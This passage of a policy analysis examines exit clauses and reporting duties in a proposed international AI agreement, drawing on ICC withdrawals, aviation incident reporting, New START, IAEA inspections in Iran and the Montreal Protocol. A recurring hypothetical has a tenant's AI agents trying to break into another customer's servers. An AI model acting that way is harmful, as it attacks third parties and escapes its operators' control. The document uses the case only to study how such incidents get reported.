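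Even if all four exits since July are due to the campaign, only about 3 per cent of members have done what the United States asked. Its earlier campaign for non-surrender agreements did much better, with about half of the members or more either signing or taking no public position. The comparison is rough because that campaign lasted about five years, while the new one had lasted only five months by December 2026. Signing a non-surrender agreement was also easier for a member than leaving, because it could sign quietly and stay in the court.

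None of the seven is among the court's main funders. Japan, the largest contributor, has defended the court and sent an official to The Hague to discuss support for its president, who is Japanese. The court would lose far more if Japan or Germany left than it loses with Chad and Naoero.

Other governments are trying to change the court from inside. At the Assembly session that opened on 30 November, Kenya proposed higher thresholds and more diplomatic consultation before the prosecutor investigates nationals of non-members. It also proposed a forum where non-members could negotiate over their objections. The Standard's *Kenya faces backlash over proposals to limit ICC powers* reports that this angered human rights groups, which fear a separate standard for powerful countries. Diplomats told Reuters that members might clarify when the court can prosecute serving leaders of non-members, and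 that one idea was to exempt soldiers on international missions, but they thought blanket immunity for non-members' nationals unlikely (Arab News, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*).

### Leaving only the part that enforces the rules

A government can also leave one part of a system and stay in the rest. The United States has done this several times with the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, either in general or for disputes under a particular treaty.

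- In 1984 the ICJ ruled that it could hear Nicaragua's case over American support for rebels and the mining of its harbours. In October 1985 the United States ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. It remained in the UN and in treaties that send particular disputes to the ICJ.
- In 2004 the ICJ found that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexicans on death row about their right to consular help. In March 2005 the United States left the optional protocol that gives the ICJ jurisdiction over such disputes, but stayed in the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which contains the right itself.
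- In 2018 Palestine sued over the American embassy's move to Jerusalem, and Iran sued over renewed sanctions. The United States left the similar protocol on diplomatic relations but kept the main convention. It ended its 1955 Treaty of Amity with Iran altogether.

In the two protocol cases, the United States kept its duties to other states but withdrew its consent for the International Court of Justice to rule on disputes about them. It had good reason to keep the duties, because the same rules protect its own diplomats and citizens abroad. But by withdrawing, it gave up a basis for suing other states. In 1979 it had used both protocols and the Treaty of Amity to sue Iran over the hostages at its embassy in Tehran.

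An AI agreement could copy this structure, with reporting in the main treaty and enforcement against non-member developers in a separate protocol. A host under pressure from the developer's home state could then leave the protocol and keep sending its compute reports. But governments might never join the protocol, especially those that expect to host foreign developers. The United States left these arrangements to avoid being sued, whereas a host would leave to avoid acting against a third party. The host may be even more willing to leave, because it would lose a customer if it stayed and would give up no legal protection if it left.

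### Exit clauses for an AI agreement

If the agreement has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not allow members to withdraw unless the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. A member could still argue, under Article 62, that circumstances had fundamentally changed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that one likely change of this kind would be a non-member gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

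#### Twelve months and no chips

MIRI's proposed treaty has unlimited duration. Under *Article XV* of the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, a state may leave on twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year, it must cooperate with the treaty's agency until the agency can certify that the state will be unable to develop or deploy dangerous AI. Under the agency's supervision, the state must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable.

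A state that withdraws can still face Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. The MIRI draft cites a precedent in the sanctions imposed on North Korea after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The wording "if it decides" lets a government judge its own reasons for leaving, so almost any reason will do. But under the conditions for withdrawal, the host in the data centre example would gain nothing by leaving to protect its tenant from an order to cut it off. Before the withdrawal took effect, the host would have to remove or destroy all the covered chips on its territory, including those the tenant rents. The tenant would lose its computing power either way, and the host would lose a data centre as well.

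The clause is less useful against a state that leaves in order to race. Such a state has a strong reason to keep its chips, and the other members can only threaten it with sanctions or force. That threat may work against a small host state but is unlikely to work against the United States or China.

#### Four months

Finke recommends a much shorter notice period. His scenario assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power used in training, and that members cannot halt one another's AI development by technical means. The main cost of breaking the agreement is then a damaged reputation. He derives the notice period as follows:

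1. A non-member that was far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre for them.
2. Members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it.
3. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took around 4 months.
4. Members should therefore be able to leave after 4 months.

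This notice period would be at the 28th percentile among the 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied in 2010, so most of them require longer notice. Finke acknowledges that the period would have to change if construction became faster. He also notes that it assumes members cannot reliably prevent or predict a non-member's growth in computing power, though large-scale monitoring of chips might allow them to.

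He gives more weight to the interests of the state that leaves than to those of the states that stay. A member that already has a large data centre does not need four months to build one, and could start a training run above the limit on the day its exit took effect. Other members would know this and might give notice at the same time as a precaution. MIRI's rule on removing chips addresses this problem, and a short notice period without such a rule makes it worse.

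The court's history also supports a longer notice period. All three governments that cancelled their withdrawals did so within the Rome Statute's one-year notice period. With four months' notice, Hungary would have been out by October 2025, six months before the election that changed its policy, and South Africa's exit would formally have taken effect a few days before the judgment that stopped it. Only the Gambia would have cancelled in time. A state that changed its mind too late could rejoin, but it would have to ratify again, and in an AI agreement several months of unmonitored training might have passed by then.

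#### Why the terms of exit affect who joins

A government that can leave easily risks less by joining. Finke makes this point about AI in particular, where governments are likely to change their minds about risks and benefits faster than in other fields. He expects governments to be more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom.

The earlier example of concentrated retaliation gives a rough estimate of how losses from leaving affect the decision to join. Membership was worth 7 to each state in normal times, and −13 to a state that the developer's home government singled out. If leaving is free, the targeted state leaves and gets 0, so it loses nothing by having joined. If it would lose 10 by leaving, it still leaves, because staying would lose it 13. A government that sees a probability p of becoming the target then expects to get 7(1 − p) − 10p, or 7 − 17p, and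 will join only if it puts p below about 41 per cent. If the loss from leaving is more than 13, the target stays and gets −13, and the limit falls to 35 per cent. The governments most likely to stay out are those that expect to be the target. They include governments that host American or Chinese developers, and the agreement needs those governments' participation most.

Easy exit, by contrast, can let an agreement collapse quickly. If each member of the five-member agreement waits for the previous exit to take effect before giving its own notice, the agreement unravels in 20 months with a four-month notice period and in five years with a twelve-month one. Members that foresee the collapse may all give notice at once, in which case the agreement ends after a single notice period. A longer period at least gives the other members more time to offer compensation, negotiate an exemption or wait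 for a new government.

Finke's main recommendation is to combine a right of withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with a fixed initial period. A new organisation, founded at the start, would have until the end of that period to specify when AI development could safely resume. A reluctant government could then expect a review and might wait for it instead of leaving. He also discusses a simpler option, in which the whole agreement expires on a set date unless members vote to renew it. However, developers who expect the agreement to lapse can use the last months to prepare larger training runs. Members might then have to tighten the limits towards the end of the term, when some governments would be least willing to enforce them.

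## What happens to incident and compute reports

A member that withdraws usually stops reporting, but an agreement can lose information even while every member stays. In the data centre example, suppose the cloud provider that owns the building notices its foreign tenant's AI agents trying to break into another customer's servers. The provider blocks them and keeps the logs. It should then report the incident to its national AI authority, which should tell the agreement's body, which should warn the other members. The provider, the authority and the body each risk something by passing the report on.

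| Who holds the information | What they risk by passing it on | How they may delay, thin or withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's engineers | Dismissal or prosecution, if their own mistake gave the agents an opening | Repair the fault and log it as routine maintenance |
| The provider | A lawsuit from the tenant for breach of confidentiality, the loss of its rent, a fine for weak security, or penalties in the home state | Spend weeks on legal review, leave out the tenant's name, or judge the incident too small to report |
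| The host government | Retaliation by the home state, and an order from the agreement's body to cut the tenant off | Classify the report, hold it until trade talks end, or send only yearly totals |
| The agreement's body | Sanctions on its staff, and silence from members if it leaks | Issue a general warning that does not identify the model |

Small losses at each stage add up. If the provider, the government and the agreement's body each pass on 80 per cent of the incidents they learn of, the other members hear of about 51 per cent. Even if the government passed on every incident, that would rise only to 64 per cent.

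The host government has a particular reason to withhold a report, because the report may lead to an order that the government does not want to carry out. Refusing the order would bring criticism and perhaps a finding of non-compliance. The government may avoid receiving the order at all by not reporting.

### Pilots and controllers in Denmark and the Netherlands

Aviation has the best figures on whether punishment reduces reporting. Pilots and air traffic controllers often know about near misses that nobody else noticed, so regulators depend on them to report them.

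Danish pilots used to report incidents without protection against publication or prosecution. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal what the reports contained. By 1998, although no one had been prosecuted, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors. Denmark's accident investigators also stopped giving the authority supplementary information.

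A new law took effect in August 2001. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) describes its three parts:

- Pilots, controllers and others have to report safety incidents, and it is illegal not to.
- Officials may not disclose the reports.
- Prosecutors may not use a report to prosecute the person who filed it.

According to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), the protection applies only if an air traffic controller reports within 72 hours, and it doesn't cover accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by alcohol or drugs.

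In the first year controllers filed 980 reports, compared with 15 the year before. Reports that two aircraft had come closer together than the rules allow only roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Most of the other new reports concerned less serious events that controllers had not previously reported. Reports of flight incidents, the category that pilots had used before the law, rose by more than 75 per cent. The increase lasted, with Denmark receiving 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007.

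The reports also revealed many cases in which aircraft might have strayed onto a runway, and the authority started a safety campaign. Recorded cases in private aviation fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. Pilots may simply have reported fewer of these cases, but the total number of reports shows no sign of a general decline in reporting.

We cannot tell how much of the increase came from confidentiality and immunity, because Denmark made reporting compulsory at the same time. The Danish air traffic service also set up a unit with six investigators, briefed its controllers, let them report electronically and told them what happened to their reports. A government that copied only the immunity might get a much smaller increase.

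The Dutch case went the other way. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet had to abandon its take-off from Amsterdam because a tug was towing another aircraft across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers. According to CANSO's *Safety Evolution Guide*, published by an association of air traffic services, the trial court fined two and acquitted one. The appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no sentence. (Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024) mentions only two convictions.)

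The guide gives the number of reported incidents caused by air traffic control in the following years:

| Year | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 45 | 36 | 26 | 27 | 45 |

Air traffic controllers' incident reports fell by 42 per cent between 2000 and 2002. If reports arrived at random, a yearly count of about 36 would typically vary by about six, so a fall of 19 is probably more than chance. The guide says that controllers reported only "comfortable" incidents and cooperated less with investigators, which suggests that the fall was not simply due to fewer mistakes. An official at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, told FlightGlobal that reporting had not fallen in the same way across Europe, which points to a local cause.

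The figures have weaknesses. They begin in the year of the prosecution, so they don't allow a clean comparison with earlier years. They also come from the Dutch air traffic service, LVNL, which wanted legal protection for its staff. Reports returned to 45 in 2004, two years before the Netherlands gave reporters that protection by law, so the law cannot have caused the recovery. LVNL's public campaign for the law may have helped.

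Interviews give some support to LVNL's explanation. *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code and Safety Reporting* (Houtman, 2009) drew on 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires, and linked tougher use of criminal law to less willingness to report in some fields. People in aviation often spoke openly to the police at first, even when this incriminated them, and became guarded only afterwards. Houtman knew both sides because he had worked for the Dutch aviation police for about 20 years before joining air traffic control. However, interviews about willingness to report cannot measure how many reports were never made.

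The evidence from the two countries supports a fairly narrow claim, that people report fewer of their own mistakes when they expect others to publish the reports or use them in court. This applies directly to an engineer who left a server open, but less well to the cloud provider, which mainly reports what somebody else did. The provider worries about being sued by the tenant and losing the rent, and immunity from prosecution would not help with either.

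### Governments that withhold information

A government may withhold information for reasons that have little to do with fear of punishment. Four disputes show different reasons, though none exactly matches enforcement against a non-member's company. In the Russian and Iranian cases, for example, the reports concerned the state's own weapons or nuclear material, whereas a host government would be reporting on a foreign tenant.

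#### Indonesia's virus samples

In early 2007 Indonesia largely stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to World Health Organization (WHO) laboratories. Indonesia had more recorded human deaths from the virus than any other country. It objected that a foreign company had used an Indonesian sample to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might be unable to afford. It continued to tell the WHO about human cases, but in 2008 its health minister said it would stop announcing each death promptly.

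Indonesia sent a few samples during the dispute, but there was no lasting settlement until May 2011, when WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, companies that receive samples promise benefits in return, such as vaccines for the WHO to distribute. Indonesia had withheld samples to get better terms from the governments that wanted them, not because anyone had punished it for reporting.

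A host government could bargain in the same way, by confirming an incident but withholding the logs until other members shared chips or safety tools. Those members would then know that something had gone wrong but would be unable to find out why.

#### Omicron in southern Africa

In November 2021 scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified a new variant of the coronavirus, later called Omicron. South Africa reported it to the WHO on 24 November. Within days the United Kingdom, the EU and the United States had restricted travel from several southern African countries. The British restrictions on these countries lasted until mid-December and the American ones until the end of the month.

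South Africa's government complained that the bans punished the country for its ability to detect variants quickly, but its scientists kept publishing their data. They had strong professional reasons to publish, and withholding the data would have gained South Africa little because other countries could soon detect the variant themselves.

This is the closest of the four cases to the host's position, because South Africa suffered for reporting a danger it had not created. It is also evidence that a government may keep reporting after such treatment. The effect on other governments is harder to see, because a health ministry that decided in 2022 to wait another week before announcing a new variant would have left no public record of its reasons.

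#### Russian nuclear data

The New START treaty, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Twice a year they exchanged figures on their missiles, launchers and bombers, and they notified each other when they moved or changed them. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume.

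On 21 February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the New START treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits but stopped supplying the data it required. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, and in March it withheld its own half-yearly figures in response.

Neither country resumed the exchange before the treaty expired in February 2026, almost three years later. The United States could still see missile silos and submarine bases by satellite, but it could not count the warheads inside each missile. In its report on 2024, the US State Department could say only that Russia had probably been near the warhead limit and may have exceeded it slightly.

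New START's expiry also ended the legal duty to report. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, Russia had offered to keep the warhead limits for another year but says it received no reply, and the Kremlin called for urgent talks in October.

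The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). That shared aim does not restore the exchange of data. In an AI agreement, a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs could similarly end compute reporting, even if nobody had objected to an enforcement order.

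#### Iran after the strikes of 2025

As a member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Iran must declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and admit inspectors. It had already cut back its cooperation in February 2021, when it stopped applying a voluntary agreement on wider inspector access and refused to give early notice of new facilities.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

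What happened next is set out in IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) and later accounts:

| Date | Event | Effect on inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections | Iran admitted inspectors to almost all the undamaged sites in Tehran, but not to the bombed ones |
| 20 November 2025 | The board demanded detailed reports on Iran's uranium | Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day |
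| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attacked again | The IAEA stopped its inspections |
| 1–3 June 2026 | Iran admitted inspectors to the Bushehr nuclear power plant | Iran gave no access to its other declared facilities |
| September 2026 | The board referred Iran to the UN Security Council | Inspectors visited Bushehr again, but no other site |

IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran* reports that the IAEA welcomed the access in Tehran. Iran Daily's *IAEA chief demands Iran’s cooperation boost with UN agency* had already reported about a dozen inspections since the June attacks.

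The most important missing information is what happened to Iran's uranium enriched close to weapons grade, which Iran has not disclosed. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it, enriched up to 60 per cent, when the first attacks began. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had lost track of the uranium for a year and a half, according to Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

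Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections legally untenable and impracticable. In November a foreign ministry spokesman said cooperation would not improve while the situation lasted, but Iran would meet its obligations as long as it remained a party to the treaty (Xinhua, *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances*, 2026). The IAEA and the four Western governments reply that the duty to cooperate cannot lapse under any circumstances and that there is no technical reason to keep inspectors out.

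The sequence suggests that a negotiated procedure restored more access than formal pressure did. But the evidence is limited, because the Cairo agreement lasted only ten weeks and never got inspectors into the bombed sites. Iran may also have things to hide at those sites, in which case gentler treatment would not have got inspectors in either.

A government that reads MIRI's draft treaty, which allows members to destroy chips by force, could also reasonably see a register of data centres as a list of targets. Of the 22 nuclear facilities that Iran had declared, the attacks of June 2025 hit seven that had held declared nuclear material. The attackers did not necessarily rely on the declarations, since foreign intelligence services already knew about the main sites.

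### Which reports others can check

A false compute report is easier to detect than a missing incident report because AI chips are physical goods from a few suppliers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* quotes an earlier description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning outsiders can find it, deny access to it and measure it. Members could compare a host's report with sales records, electricity use and satellite images.

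If each advanced chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, a data centre with the 20,000 chips its host declared should draw about 28 megawatts. If the grid operator's records show 140 megawatts, the building may contain 100,000 chips, and inspectors have good reason to ask questions.

Electricity use does not reveal what the chips are doing. At the rate used earlier in this comparison of thresholds, 100,000 Nvidia H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. They would use a similar amount of power answering customers' questions over the same period. To tell the difference, the agreement's body would need logs from the data centre.

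The IAEA has faced the same limit in Iran. It saw regular traffic in commercial satellite images near the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but it could not tell whether the uranium was still there. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran has declared at Isfahan.

Incident reports depend much more on candour than compute reports do. If the tenant's agents tried to break into another customer's servers and failed, the only traces may be in the logs of the provider and the tenant. No satellite would reveal the attempt, and the other customer might never notice it. Even in aviation, where radar records every flight, a Eurocontrol official speaking to FlightGlobal estimated that controllers probably left more than ten incidents unreported for each one they reported.

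A penalty for failing to report is a weak deterrent when the authority rarely discovers the failure. Suppose that a provider would lose 2 million euros in business by reporting its tenant, and would be fined 10 million if the authority discovered that it had stayed silent. A provider that cares only about money will report if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent. A chance that high seems plausible for an undeclared building full of chips, but not for a failed break-in that nobody else saw.

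#### What monitoring reveals

In a 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Mark Daley, a Canadian computer scientist, argues that each additional check may expose strategically valuable information. He begins with the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet Union offered three. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

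Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance and let monitors follow them. To check that a run stays below a threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily the developer uses them. The answers could also show how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

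Analysts can learn a lot by combining even summary figures. A series of reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's chips are. AI makes such analysis easier, so a government has to consider what a rival could infer from stored reports years later. If it limits the reports, domestic opponents of the agreement can cite the remaining uncertainty to demand more monitoring. Daley's central claim is that these problems interact, so solving one can make another worse.

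Daley proposes a solution he calls "filterability". The monitoring system should separate what members need to know, such as whether a run exceeded the limit, from everything else. The inspected country should also be able to verify what the system collected, kept and passed on. Chips that use cryptography to report on their own use might make this possible. Daley accepts that nobody has shown that it would work against a determined state.

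In the data centre example, this argument gives the home state a legitimate complaint. If the tenant is American and China is a member, the host's compute report may give Chinese officials useful information about an American laboratory. The United States could retaliate over that disclosure even if it accepted the limit on training. The host could reduce the problem by reporting only whether the run was above or below the threshold, but other members would then have to trust its calculation.

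In Daley's example, two countries both expect to gain from early warning. He recognises that a country with a large and lasting lead might have no reason to accept monitoring. If a developer's home state is not a member, the host would be disclosing information about the developer even though its government never agreed to monitoring or to the exchange.

### Ways to protect reports

#### Confidentiality

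In Denmark, an official who reveals a report commits an offence, but the authority publishes statistics without names. This lets the public follow the general level of safety while protecting the privacy of people who file reports. An AI agreement could treat incidents the same way, by sending the full report to the agreement's body and a shorter warning to everyone else.

AI reports would be harder to keep anonymous than aviation reports, because only a few companies train the most advanced models and only a few data centres can host them. Denmark, by comparison, had more than 6,000 aviation licence holders. If the agreement's body warned members about a system trained on 50,000 chips in a Gulf state, many readers could guess the tenant, the provider and the host. Confidentiality would still delay the news and make it harder to prove, which might prevent a lawsuit but probably not retaliation.

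#### Limits on use as evidence

Dutch law now protects people who report their own mistakes, unless they acted with intent or gross negligence. LVNL (2024) describes the main rules:

- Prosecutors may not use a report as evidence in a criminal case against the person who filed it.
- They may use it as evidence against other people.
- They need a judge's permission to obtain material from an air traffic service's internal safety investigation after a compulsory report.

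Prosecutors also meet the aviation industry four times a year to discuss real cases and decide what counts as gross negligence. LVNL says there has been no prosecution in civil, commercial aviation for more than ten years and that trust has grown on both sides. LVNL helped design the system, so it is not a neutral judge.

A promise that covers only the original incident report can fail to protect the reporter if investigators later publish the same facts. In Switzerland, for example, a prosecutor used a published accident investigation report to charge an air traffic controller in 2014. A district court acquitted the controller in 2016, but a higher court found negligence in December 2018 and the controller appealed, according to SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference.

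The Dutch distinction between reporters and other people would suit the data centre example. The provider could report the break-in without fear that the authority would use the report to fine it for weak security, though the authority could still use the report against the tenant. A national law could also protect the provider from a claim for breach of contract. But the law would not protect the provider in the tenant's home state, where a court might apply different rules, and it would not replace the lost rent.

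#### A separate body for incident reports

Confidentiality is easier to trust when the people who receive the reports do not impose the penalties. In the British aviation system in 2004, the department that handled incident reports did not regulate airlines or pilots. New Zealand's aviation authority kept safety investigations separate from law enforcement and let information pass between them only if somebody had been reckless.

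New Zealand's experience also shows that a policy of restraint may not be enough. The country's aviation law still made ordinary carelessness an offence, and the aviation authority believed this made many people hesitate to report. It wanted parliament to change the law so that people who reported no longer had to rely on the discretion of the authority's director.

An AI agreement could set up an incident office with its own staff and records. The office would look for common causes of incidents and warn members about faulty models, but it could not propose an order against a developer. It would pass a case to the enforcement staff only under published conditions, such as signs of a deliberate attack or an imminent danger to life.

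Separating incident reporting from enforcement would work less well between governments than within one country. The member states that read the incident office's warnings would also vote on enforcement, knowing what was in them. The IAEA combines the two functions, since its inspectors report to a board that can refer a state to the Security Council. Iran accuses the agency of one-sided reports, though a state that wants to avoid inspection would probably make that accusation however the agency was organised.

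An agreement could not separate compute reports from enforcement in this way, because the reports lose much of their value if nobody can act on them.

#### Duties that survive disputes

Negotiators could require members to keep reporting during any disagreement over enforcement, but the Iranian case shows that such wording does not guarantee reports. The IAEA insists that Iran's duty to report cannot lapse, yet it still has not received the information. The UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) explains that the IAEA's position has given other governments a clear basis for finding a breach and referring Iran to the Security Council. The referral came more than a year after the board's finding.

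Routine national rules that also serve other purposes may help more than a strict duty to report. Members could collect the data through such rules, much as ships kept reporting their fuel use, and airlines filed their first emissions figures, while governments argued over payment. A host country that needs electricity and chip data for its own energy planning has a reason to keep collecting it during a dispute, even if it temporarily stops sending it abroad.

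Sealed records could fill part of the gap once relations improve. Iran and the IAEA tried a similar arrangement in February 2021. Cameras kept recording at some sites, but Iran held the recordings and would hand them over only if the parties revived the 2015 nuclear deal. They did not, and Iran removed 27 of the cameras in June 2022. For AI, the host and a neutral third country could each hold an encrypted copy that neither could open alone, so that the host could not destroy the record by itself.

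An agreement could also plan for reporting to restart in stages. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in November 2026 the IAEA proposed "incremental steps" towards normal inspections in Iran. A host that had stopped reporting might first resume incident warnings, then confirm the number of chips, and only later reveal individual training runs. The host would regain some trust early without conceding the whole dispute at once.

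#### Reports that nobody may act on

One objection to all these protections is that they shield offenders. If a report can never lead to a penalty, a developer could break the rules on purpose, report it within 72 hours and claim immunity. Victims might lose their best evidence. Members might also learn from reports that a training run is becoming more dangerous, but be forbidden by their own rules to stop it.

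Aviation specialists largely accept the first part of this objection. The Global Aviation Information Network's guide says that a no-blame culture is neither feasible nor desirable, and that employees would not find a blanket amnesty credible. In its foreword, the psychologist James Reason estimates that aviation organisations judge only around 10 per cent of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. The rules can therefore protect most reporters while excluding people who acted recklessly or deliberately.

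An example shows how such an exception might affect reporting and punishment. Suppose there are 100 incidents and 10 of them involve recklessness. If the authorities can punish everyone, people report 30 per cent of all incidents, including 3 of the reckless ones. The authorities then promise not to punish honest mistakes, and people report 80 per cent of the 90 honest mistakes, or 72. Reckless people have no new reason to report, so they still report 3. The authorities now know about 75 incidents instead of 30 and can punish as many reckless people as before.

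The example assumes that reporters trust the authorities to tell a mistake from recklessness. Its share of deliberate violations is also based on individual pilots and controllers, who rarely gain anything from an unsafe act. An AI company may gain a great deal by skipping a safety test, so the share could be much higher.

The second part of the objection is more serious for AI, because a model that is still running may be dangerous no matter who is to blame. Members could still use a report to stop the danger even if they were banned from using it to punish someone. Danish pilots kept their immunity, but the authority still acted on what they reported. In an AI agreement, an incident report could justify the temporary pause described earlier, but a fine or a permanent cut-off would require independent evidence.

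A pause would still hurt the tenant and might bring retaliation against the host, so some reports would not be filed. Members would have to accept losing more reports if their main aim were to prevent superintelligence. An agreement mainly concerned with faulty products and cyberattacks would do better to protect incident reports strongly and base enforcement on compute reports, which outsiders can partly check.

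## When enforcement brings non-members in

Pressure on a non-member can lead it to join, which benefits the existing members. In the five-member example, retaliation left member 5 with a loss of 2, which was enough to start the collapse. If a sixth state joins and sends its reports, every existing member gains another 2, so member 5 breaks even. If the new member is the developer's home state, retaliation also stops, and each of the five existing members gets 9. This assumes the new member reports as honestly as the existing members.

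The best evidence that this can happen comes from the ozone layer, Atlantic tuna and money laundering.

### The ozone treaty's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol limits the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It also restricts trade with states that have not joined. Under the current text, in UNEP's *Article 4*, members must:

- refuse imports of the original group of chemicals from non-members (since 1990) and exports to them (since 1993)
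- refuse imports of listed products that contain those chemicals, unless they have formally objected to the list
- discourage exports of the technology for making or using the chemicals, and give no new aid, credit or insurance for exports that would help a non-member produce them.

Technology for recycling the chemicals or developing alternatives is exempt from the third rule, so members can still help an outsider to comply.

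A non-member can also avoid the trade ban without joining. Members may trade with it if they decide at their meeting that it obeys the limits, applies the trade ban itself and has submitted its data. A similar rule in an AI agreement would suit a government that could not get a treaty through its parliament. The country's developers would keep their access to chips, and members would receive its compute reports.

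The ban applies to each chemical separately, so a state that has not accepted the controls on a newer chemical counts as a non-member for trade in that chemical, even if it joined the treaty years ago. An AI agreement that lowered its training threshold could similarly deny the newest chips to members that rejected the change, while letting them stay in the agreement.

The Montreal Protocol had about 30 members when it entered into force in January 1989, and they used more than four-fifths of the world's CFCs. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Besides the ban on trade with non-members, another reason was a fund, agreed in 1990, to help developing countries pay for the switch away from CFCs. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund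 was agreed and before the ban on exports to non-members began, so either the fund or the ban could explain the timing.

South Korea is better evidence that the ban brought countries in. It also joined in 1992, although it then used too much CFC per person to qualify for the treaty's concessions to developing countries. It exported refrigerators and cars with air conditioning, and a ban on products could have hurt those exports.

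Chemical companies developed substitutes that cost less than many governments had feared. We cannot observe how many states would have joined without the ban, because it covered all non-members from the same date and most of them joined before members had to use it much. States probably joined because the ban made it expensive to stay out and the fund and substitutes made joining affordable. An AI agreement that copied only the ban would probably bring in fewer non-members.

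### Import bans on Atlantic tuna

The tuna case is a closer parallel to AI because the real targets of enforcement were private operators. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets catch limits for its members' fleets. In the 1990s many shipowners avoided the limits by registering their vessels in Belize, Honduras or Panama, which were not members and sold registration to foreigners. An AI developer could similarly move its legal headquarters to a state without AI rules while its owners, engineers and customers stayed where they were.

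ICCAT first had to find out who was catching the fish, so it introduced a document for shipments of frozen bluefin tuna in September 1993 and for fresh bluefin in June 1994, according to FAO's *ICCAT Recommendations & Resolutions Relating to Compliance*. The documents showed that vessels from all three states were exporting large amounts of bluefin. Observers had also seen Belizean and Honduran vessels in the Mediterranean during the closed season, when bluefin spawn (ICCAT 1996). ICCAT named the three states in 1995 and decided a year later that its members should refuse their bluefin.

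| | Panama | Honduras | Belize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response before the ban | Replied several times and adopted a resolution | Replied but did not act | Did not reply |
| Start of the bluefin ban | January 1998 | August 1997 | August 1997 |
| What it did about its fleet | Cut its register to 85 vessels with an international fishing licence | Cancelled or suspended all 269 international fishing vessels by October 2000 | Removed 668 ships of all kinds in 2001 and revised its laws |
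| Joined ICCAT | December 1998 | January 2001 | 2005 |
| End of the ban | Agreed in 1999 | September 2002 | Planned for January 2004 |

(ICCAT's own documents disagree about Honduras. ICCAT (2001) dates its accession to January 2000 and ICCAT (2002) to January 2001. The later date is more likely, since NOAA (2000), a US government agency's press release from that November, still calls Honduras a non-member.)

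Panama started to comply before the ban took effect. The ban was due to start in January 1998 unless ICCAT decided by the end of its 1997 meeting that Panama had brought its fishing practices into line (ICCAT 1996). Panama stopped registering vessels to fish for Atlantic bluefin in November 1997 (ICCAT 1999). The ban still went ahead, and when members agreed to lift it, they had evidence that some Panamanian vessels were breaking the rules. ICCAT later postponed a ban on bigeye tuna from Honduras in recognition of the country's efforts. The three bans on Belize were set to lapse in January 2004 unless the next ICCAT meeting found that Belize had not finished its reforms (ICCAT 2002).

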